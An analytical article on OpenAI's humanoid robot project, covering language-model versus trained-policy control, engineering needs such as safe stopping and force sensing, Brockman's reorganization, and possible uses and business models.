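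The models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Dishes and wet cloth are awkward because they slip or change shape when the hand touches them. Altman's long-term aim is a personal robot for everyone, and that robot would have to handle both.

Every model managed to walk the robot to its goal without moving a package. Anthropic had found in July that the leading models of the time could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, so a faster program almost certainly handled balance in November too, whether or not the model had written it.

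Real robots are further behind. On the hardest real tasks in a version of RoboDojo, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. Playground projects that, if progress continues at the pace since September, such a model would finish nine in ten within a year. Each finished task would then take about three minutes and $12, purely because the model would fail less often. This implies that one attempt already takes about three minutes and $12, but nine in ten attempts fail. Three minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour costs $1.50, so even if the projection comes true, token prices would have to fall by seven-eighths to match the wage, not counting the cost of the robot.

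### Robots that keep a trained policy

Google DeepMind has used trained models to run Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. The robot took metal brackets from a bin and put them into assigned containers in the order that production needed them. Gemini Robotics ER followed the process and Gemini Robotics 2.5 handled movement, and Google reported a 96% success rate.

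Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training improved the robot markedly and that its performance dropped only a little when it moved to the Mercedes line. The trial covered a single sorting task, and the companies have not published long-term failure rates or costs. At 96%, a robot handling one bracket a minute would make a mistake about every 25 minutes, and somebody would have to correct it.

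Training a policy for a new task also takes less data and computing than it used to, which weakens one of the main arguments for doing without such training. Nvidia introduced its GR00T 2 model at CoRL, the conference where OpenAI left its booth empty. The model uses recent video, an instruction and the state of the robot's joints to predict the next stretch of video and the movements that go with it. The robot carries out those movements, and the process repeats. On 50 tasks for which Nvidia had not trained it on that robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time. Its success rate rose to 95% after the researchers gave it five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of recordings, and trained it for about half an hour on one graphics card.

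The 50 tasks each needed under three minutes of recordings, or less than two and a half hours in total. That is much less than the San Francisco laboratory could collect in a day, although GR00T 2 had already learned from a great deal of other data. If OpenAI's policies could adapt as quickly, its engineers could fit redesigned gripper fingers in the morning and have a working policy by the evening, provided somebody still maintained a policy for the robot.

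Precise work still seems to need training on the real machine. On 5 November Wang Xingxing of Unitree said the best general-purpose models understand and plan well but tend to get stuck in the last few millimeters when fitting parts together. Nvidia used reinforcement learning on real robots for tasks of this kind and reached 94% for plugging in a cable and 96% for a charger, 凤凰网 reports. The robots had practiced each task, so these figures can't be compared with Astra's average over many unfamiliar tasks. They do show that today's hardware can do the kind of work OpenAI would need in a data center.

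The two kinds of model also work well together. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has gone out of sight. Astra looks through stored images and chooses the next step, and π0.5 carries it out. After each stretch of movement, a small third model checks whether the step is complete. The system calls Astra again only when the step is complete or something relevant to the task happens.

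This system succeeded in 79.1% of attempts, averaging only 3.6 calls to Astra and 81 seconds per attempt. If each call took as long as in Nvidia's study, the system would spend about 67 of those seconds waiting for Astra. The arm would be idle for much of that time, but it would not have to stop before every movement.

Most roboticists seem to expect some such combination. Huxiu reports the investor 陈哲's impression that attendees at IROS, a large robotics conference held in late September, fell into three camps. About a third thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general-purpose and robot models to do different jobs, and the rest thought general-purpose models would never really master the physical world. That was before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the first group may have grown since.

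### The work left for the engineers

A robot that combines these models has to make decisions at very different speeds. In the table below, the figure for Astra comes from Nvidia, and the other two are typical round numbers.

| What decides | Time for one decision | How far a part on the belt moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, called directly | 18.56 seconds | 4.64 m |
| Robot policy, 10 decisions a second | 0.1 seconds | 2.5 cm |
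| Control loop, 500 cycles a second | 0.002 seconds | 0.5 mm |

Astra can work out which container the next bracket goes into while the robot is still placing the previous one, but only the control loop can react in time when a bracket touches a container's rim. Even if Astra made every plan correctly, the engineers would still have to build that loop.

It is less clear whether Chen's researchers or Brockman's engineers would build the policy. If the researchers give up specialized policies because they expect Astra to replace them, the engineers may have to train their own or adapt an existing one. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents Nvidia's GR00T 2 as part of a set of open technologies, so it is one candidate. OpenAI would not like to show its first humanoid with an Nvidia model controlling the hands, but that might be the sensible choice for a prototype.

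The policy also affects the robot's computer. A policy that runs on board needs a powerful processor, which in a humanoid shares a battery with the motors. A 500-watt computer would empty a one-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours even if the robot never moved. The engineers have to choose the processor, battery and cooling early, so it would be prudent to leave room for the computing power needed to run a policy on board. The robot could still use a distant model.

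Touch and force sensors matter whichever model controls the robot. Cameras are of little use in the last few millimeters of inserting a plug, because the hand usually hides it. But an engineer can't just send the raw sensor readings to Astra. A single force sensor taking 500 readings a second produces 9,280 during one call, and the connector would have bent by the time Astra responded. The local software has to react to the force on its own and then send the model a short summary, for example that the plug met resistance on its left side after four millimeters. Someone who knows both the sensor and the model should decide what goes into that summary.

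Better sensors might not fix Astra's weakness in precise work. RoboDojo tests models on camera images, and the specialized policies, presumably using the same images, succeeded four or five times as often as Astra. Part of the problem therefore lies in how Astra controls movement. Still, a person plugging in a cable behind a desk works almost entirely by feel, which a robot without touch sensors couldn't do.

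Most importantly, the engineers have to build a safe way for the robot to stop. Huxiu reports that Astra tends to focus on the user's instruction and miss unintended changes to its surroundings. It might put the bracket in the right container but knock over a cup on the way. If a person steps in front of the arm, the robot has to slow down or stop within a fraction of a second, using sensors and software that don't depend on Astra, the policy or the network.

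Stopping safely is harder for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to a bench. The arm can cut the power to its motors and lock its brakes. A two-legged humanoid that does the same will fall over, perhaps onto the person it stopped to protect, so it needs enough power and control to lower itself or stand still. It also needs a way to deal with whatever it is carrying. A wheeled base would make stopping much easier, which is a good reason to put the first working robots on wheels even if the one in Altman's demonstration has legs.

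OpenAI could buy some of this ready-made. In October, Nvidia announced a reference humanoid (a standard design for other robot makers) and a runtime (the software that runs models on a robot), according to *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026). Nvidia is developing the robot with Agile Robots and expects to release it in the first quarter of 2027. A standard body would let OpenAI's researchers test Astra on a humanoid without waiting for the engineers in Applied to finish one. It would also give those engineers a benchmark, because a custom robot is worth its cost only if it does something the standard one cannot, such as plugging in cables reliably for hours at a time.

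## Where a robot would fit among the products Brockman runs

Whether a custom robot is worth its cost also depends on who will use it. The engineers building it now work in an organization that sells ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and access to OpenAI's models, and has not yet sold any machines. Altman has talked about robots for building sites, data centers and eventually everyone's home, but OpenAI has not announced a robot product for any of them.

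### The organization the engineers joined

Brockman took over OpenAI's products in April 2026, standing in for Fidji Simo when she went on medical leave, and officially took charge of product strategy in May. OpenAI expected Simo to return, but she left in July. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* quotes an internal memo, obtained by Wired, about working "with maximum focus toward the agentic future". AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and testing a program. Brockman wanted to use them to win both consumers and businesses, and the company wanted a simpler range of products before a stock-market listing.

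The May reorganization created four product areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product*. None involved robots at the time, so the last column of this table is only a guess at the closest match.

| Product area | Leader in May 2026 | Possible connection with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Models that other robot makers use |
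| Enterprise | Nick Turley | Robots for factories and warehouses |
| Consumer | Ashley Alexander | A personal robot |
| Infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | None obvious |

By early December, OpenAI had not said whether the robot engineers had joined one of these areas or formed a fifth, and it had not named anyone in Applied as their leader. For now, a separate group reporting directly to Brockman would make more sense than the consumer area, which Altman's talk of personal robots might suggest. Engineers choosing gears for a prototype have little to gain from joining a team that adds features to ChatGPT every week.

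By late August, Brockman also ran the scaling arm and oversaw the company's infrastructure build-out, according to The Verge. That month OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, with Dali Rajic from the security company Wiz, and Brockman made Joy Jiao head of life sciences, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported in November that Brockman himself had told Dresser her time at OpenAI was ending. Jiao's job focuses on research, so long-term work would not be entirely out of place under Brockman. Still, The Information's headline suggests that cybersecurity was his newest interest at about the time he gained the robot engineers.

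Brockman's views on language models make him likely to support using Astra as a robot's brain, but they are much weaker evidence of whether he wants to pay for a body. In April, after OpenAI had closed Sora, he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's core language models were the right architecture to bet on. He thought the debate about how far text models can go was settled, and expected them to reach artificial general intelligence.

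Brockman also has to choose between projects. Hayden Field of The Verge said that OpenAI's research side complains of getting too little computing power while the product side wants all of it, and she expected Brockman to face hard decisions. Nothing published from the May memo mentions robots, though one could call a robot an agent with a body. The Decoder found it unclear what OpenAI hoped to gain from robotics, given the company's shift toward agents.

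On the other hand, Field reported that people were advising OpenAI to set itself apart from Anthropic before the listing, and one attorney told her it needed hardware and other consumer products to do that. Field also thought OpenAI would be wary of dropping hardware after promoting it so heavily, because it might look as foolish as Meta did over the metaverse. That hardware was mainly the device from Jony Ive's team, but quietly dropping Altman's humanoid would cause some of the same embarrassment.

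### What Altman has promised, and when

In his hiring post of 31 May, Altman put infrastructure work first and a personal robot for everyone later. Mossalgue cautions in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* that OpenAI has not confirmed this order as a product roadmap.

Mossalgue traces the promise that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoids to an interview that Alex Heath published in TIME on 26 August. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, which summarizes the TIME article, lists humanoid robots alongside custom chips, data centers, consumer hardware and possibly brain-computer interfaces as parts of one broad vision. Altman made much the same promise in the first episode of the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September. Heath runs Sources, so the article and the episode may draw on the same conversation.

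IT之家's *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the podcast. Altman argued that a human shape makes sense because people have built the world to suit their own bodies. He said OpenAI would also make robots of other shapes where a human one has no practical advantage, such as in data centers. He did not expect humanoids to go straight into ordinary homes. He would rather use robots first for industrial work such as building and maintaining data centers, with a personal robot as a long-term aim.

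The 2027 date apparently comes from an interview with Fortune. bdnews24.com's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027", and adds that he thought humanoids would not be common on the streets for several more years. It mentions both the podcast and Fortune but doesn't say where he gave the date. Fortune is much more likely, because Ведомости's *Глава OpenAI анонсировал презентацию человекоподобного робота в 2027 году* (2026) reported the planned demonstration on 13 September, one day after Fortune published its interview and nearly two weeks after the podcast. Fortune's written article, Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), concentrates on safety and the stock-market listing, and Fortune published the full interview as a video.

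Many reports about the humanoid in October, including Parvez's, seem to have repeated what Altman said in September, though they presented it as new. His known statements about the 2027 target therefore all predate the reorganization. Shao repeated the target on 13 November in the article that broke the news about the team, but she presents it as Altman's aim and does not attribute it to the spokesperson who answered her questions. OpenAI has not withdrawn the date, but it isn't clear that anyone there confirmed it again after moving the engineers.

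Even a successful demonstration would be little evidence of when a product might follow. If a robot completes any given task nine times in ten, a demonstration of three tasks would go perfectly about 73% of the time, and if OpenAI filmed it five times, the chance of at least one perfect take would be over 99%. A customer who gave the same robot 100 tasks a day would see about ten failures a day. The demonstration also needs only one robot, which engineers can adjust by hand until an hour before.

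Koetsier (2026), in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*, noted in September that OpenAI had no prototype to show and no delivery date. He also quotes Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid, calling such a robot "the hardest product to scale manufacturing". Altman thinks the brain is the harder half. Both may be right, because Altman is talking about getting one robot to work and Musk about making them in large numbers.

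### The device from Jony Ive's team

OpenAI's other hardware project is much further along. By July 2026 the company had finalized the design of its first consumer device, which it hoped to ship as early as 2027, according to *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that describes the device as something like a home speaker, with moving parts that imitate human behavior. More than 400 people work in OpenAI's hardware group, in a building across San Francisco from the headquarters. Ive is not an employee, but his firm LoveFrom supplies the design.

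OpenAI bought Ive's startup in May 2025, so a speaker with a few moving parts will have taken an experienced team at least most of two years. The gap between its final design and first delivery is at least half a year. If OpenAI settled the humanoid's design around a demonstration in late 2027, the same gap would put the first deliveries in 2028 at the earliest. A later date seems more likely, because a humanoid is far harder to make and test than a speaker.

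Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI may delay the device. Apple accuses two of its former employees, including Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of taking confidential information about suppliers and unreleased products. OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the claims have merit. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Cardozo, told Forlini and Herrera that the lawsuit was more likely to slow and reshape the project than to end it. OpenAI might have to keep some files or employees away from the work, redo some engineering or replace a supplier.

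All this would matter to the robot if the two projects shared people or suppliers, but there is little sign that they do. The closest they come to sharing staff is the supply chain team, which receives manufacturers' proposals for both. No source shows engineers working on both products, a common supplier or a common budget, and Forlini and Herrera do not mention the robot. The device's moving parts need motors, but a motor that tilts a speaker has very little in common with one that lifts a robot's arm. If OpenAI separates some of the device's staff and files because of the lawsuit, sharing between the projects would become harder.

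It is also unclear whether Brockman manages the device. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that both divisions answered directly to Altman, and nobody has reported a later change for the device. OpenAI's statement to Fortune placed the robot engineers in Applied. Tan's title suggests he would be a natural head for all of OpenAI's hardware, including robots, but the simplest way to arrange that would have been to move the engineers into his group.

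### Robots for OpenAI's own data centers

Work on OpenAI's own infrastructure is the best-supported of the robot's possible uses. Altman put it first in May and again in September. The move to Applied could also help most here, because Brockman now oversees both the people building the robot and the infrastructure build-out it might work on. He could arrange a trial without finding a customer or negotiating a contract. OpenAI would still need permission at sites that a partner such as Oracle builds or runs.

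Building a data center and maintaining one are rather different jobs. A construction site changes every day, and much of the work is heavy. In a finished data center, the floors are flat and the racks look alike, but a robot has to handle small connectors without bending them. It is hard to use the same gears for joints strong enough for construction and sensitive enough for maintenance. Altman has named both jobs, and the engineers would need to know fairly soon which comes first.

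OpenAI may use a robot other than the humanoid for this work. 澎湃新闻's *山姆·奥特曼首次明确表态* (2026), another Chinese report on the podcast, reports that OpenAI is developing special data-center robots alongside the humanoid. A wheeled machine with two arms and a lift could reach every shelf of a rack. OpenAI might then show a humanoid in 2027 while a simpler robot does the first useful work, and the two projects would compete for the same engineers.

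Mossalgue suggests judging such robots by which jobs they finish, how often a person has to step in and how much useful work they do between interruptions. The second measure alone can determine whether a robot is worth using. Suppose a technician needs five minutes to replace a cable, or 500 minutes for a hundred. A robot can do the work alone, but each time it fails, the technician spends 15 minutes walking over, finding the fault and finishing the job. If it fails one time in ten, the hundred cables take 150 minutes of the technician's time. If it fails four times in ten, they take 600 minutes, and OpenAI would be better off without the robot. Even before counting the cost of the machine, the robot saves time only if it fails less than about one time in three.

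Using robots internally would bring in no revenue, which may be awkward in an organization that sells products. But Brockman could defend the expense as part of the construction budget, which is so large that a few dozen robots would add little to it.

### Selling the robot, or only the model

Selling robots would best fit the organization's name. Applied has salespeople, support staff and contracts with large companies, which a research team lacks. Judging by its job advertisements, OpenAI had begun preparing for customers before the reorganization. Since Altman doesn't expect humanoids in ordinary homes soon, the first buyers would presumably be businesses.

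A robot would be hard to prioritize because Brockman's other products grow much faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers rose 32% in July, Axios reports, and the company expected those customers to provide half of all revenue by the end of 2026. Total revenue is about $40 billion a year. At an assumed price of $40,000, OpenAI would have to sell 10,000 robots a year to increase total revenue by 1%. By comparison, 1X's agreement with EQT covers up to 10,000 robots over five years. A sales chief with targets to meet before a stock-market listing would have good reason to spend the time on Codex instead.

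Patience makes more sense if the market keeps growing. According to Koetsier, global humanoid shipments rose 272% in the first half of 2026, nearly quadrupling. But most of those robots came from companies that already have factories and customers, and by 2028 OpenAI would be competing with their third or fourth models.

OpenAI could leave building robots to those companies and sell them its models. This is already happening to some extent. Unitree has connected GPT-6 to its robots, and 1X advertises a custom OpenAI model. Sottiaux's area already runs the service that sells developers access to the models, so this business belongs in Applied. It needs no factory, and Altman has said that a robot's form matters less than its brain.

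It could also bring in $36,500 a year per robot, close to the assumed price of the robot itself, if each robot did 100 tasks a day and OpenAI charged a dollar for the model each time. But Nvidia's researchers estimated $36.40 in model use for each task that Astra completed as an agent, so the cost would have to fall by about 97% for OpenAI to break even at a dollar per task, and further for it to make a profit.

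Selling robots would make it harder for OpenAI to sell models to other robot makers. Koetsier expects OpenAI's humanoid to put pressure on robot makers that license their AI from others, and these are the companies that would buy OpenAI's models. A company that suspects its supplier of planning a rival product will hesitate to share its designs or its recordings of failures, and may build its own model, as Figure did. Brockman runs both businesses, so he can at least decide between them. The robot engineers would have reason to fear a decision to sell only models, because OpenAI would then need a few good robots for testing but no gearbox designers.

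OpenAI has not said that it plans a separate product for robot makers. The evidence for one is mostly that outsiders have connected its models to robots with good results. This may be enough for OpenAI to end up supplying robot makers without having planned to.

### Machines for gathering data

OpenAI may instead use its robots only to record training data, and never sell them or put them to work. Koetsier thinks the need for real-world data is the main reason to build robots, and The Decoder made a similar guess in May. OpenAI's job ads for data-collection staff partly support this view, though Mossalgue notes that the ad she examined does not show that OpenAI has a fleet producing valuable data.

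Collecting more data is a weak reason to design a new robot. According to Mossalgue, Figure reported using about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings for its first Helix model. OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory could plausibly record that much in a day on the arms it already has.

If the robots turn out to be only recording equipment, Applied is a risky place for them. Brockman's organization would pay for the motors, repairs and engineers' salaries, while the benefit would go to Chen's models. The researchers could pay Applied for each usable hour of recordings, but the engineers would then depend on a single buyer, and those researchers are now trying to find out how much a robot can do without any recordings.
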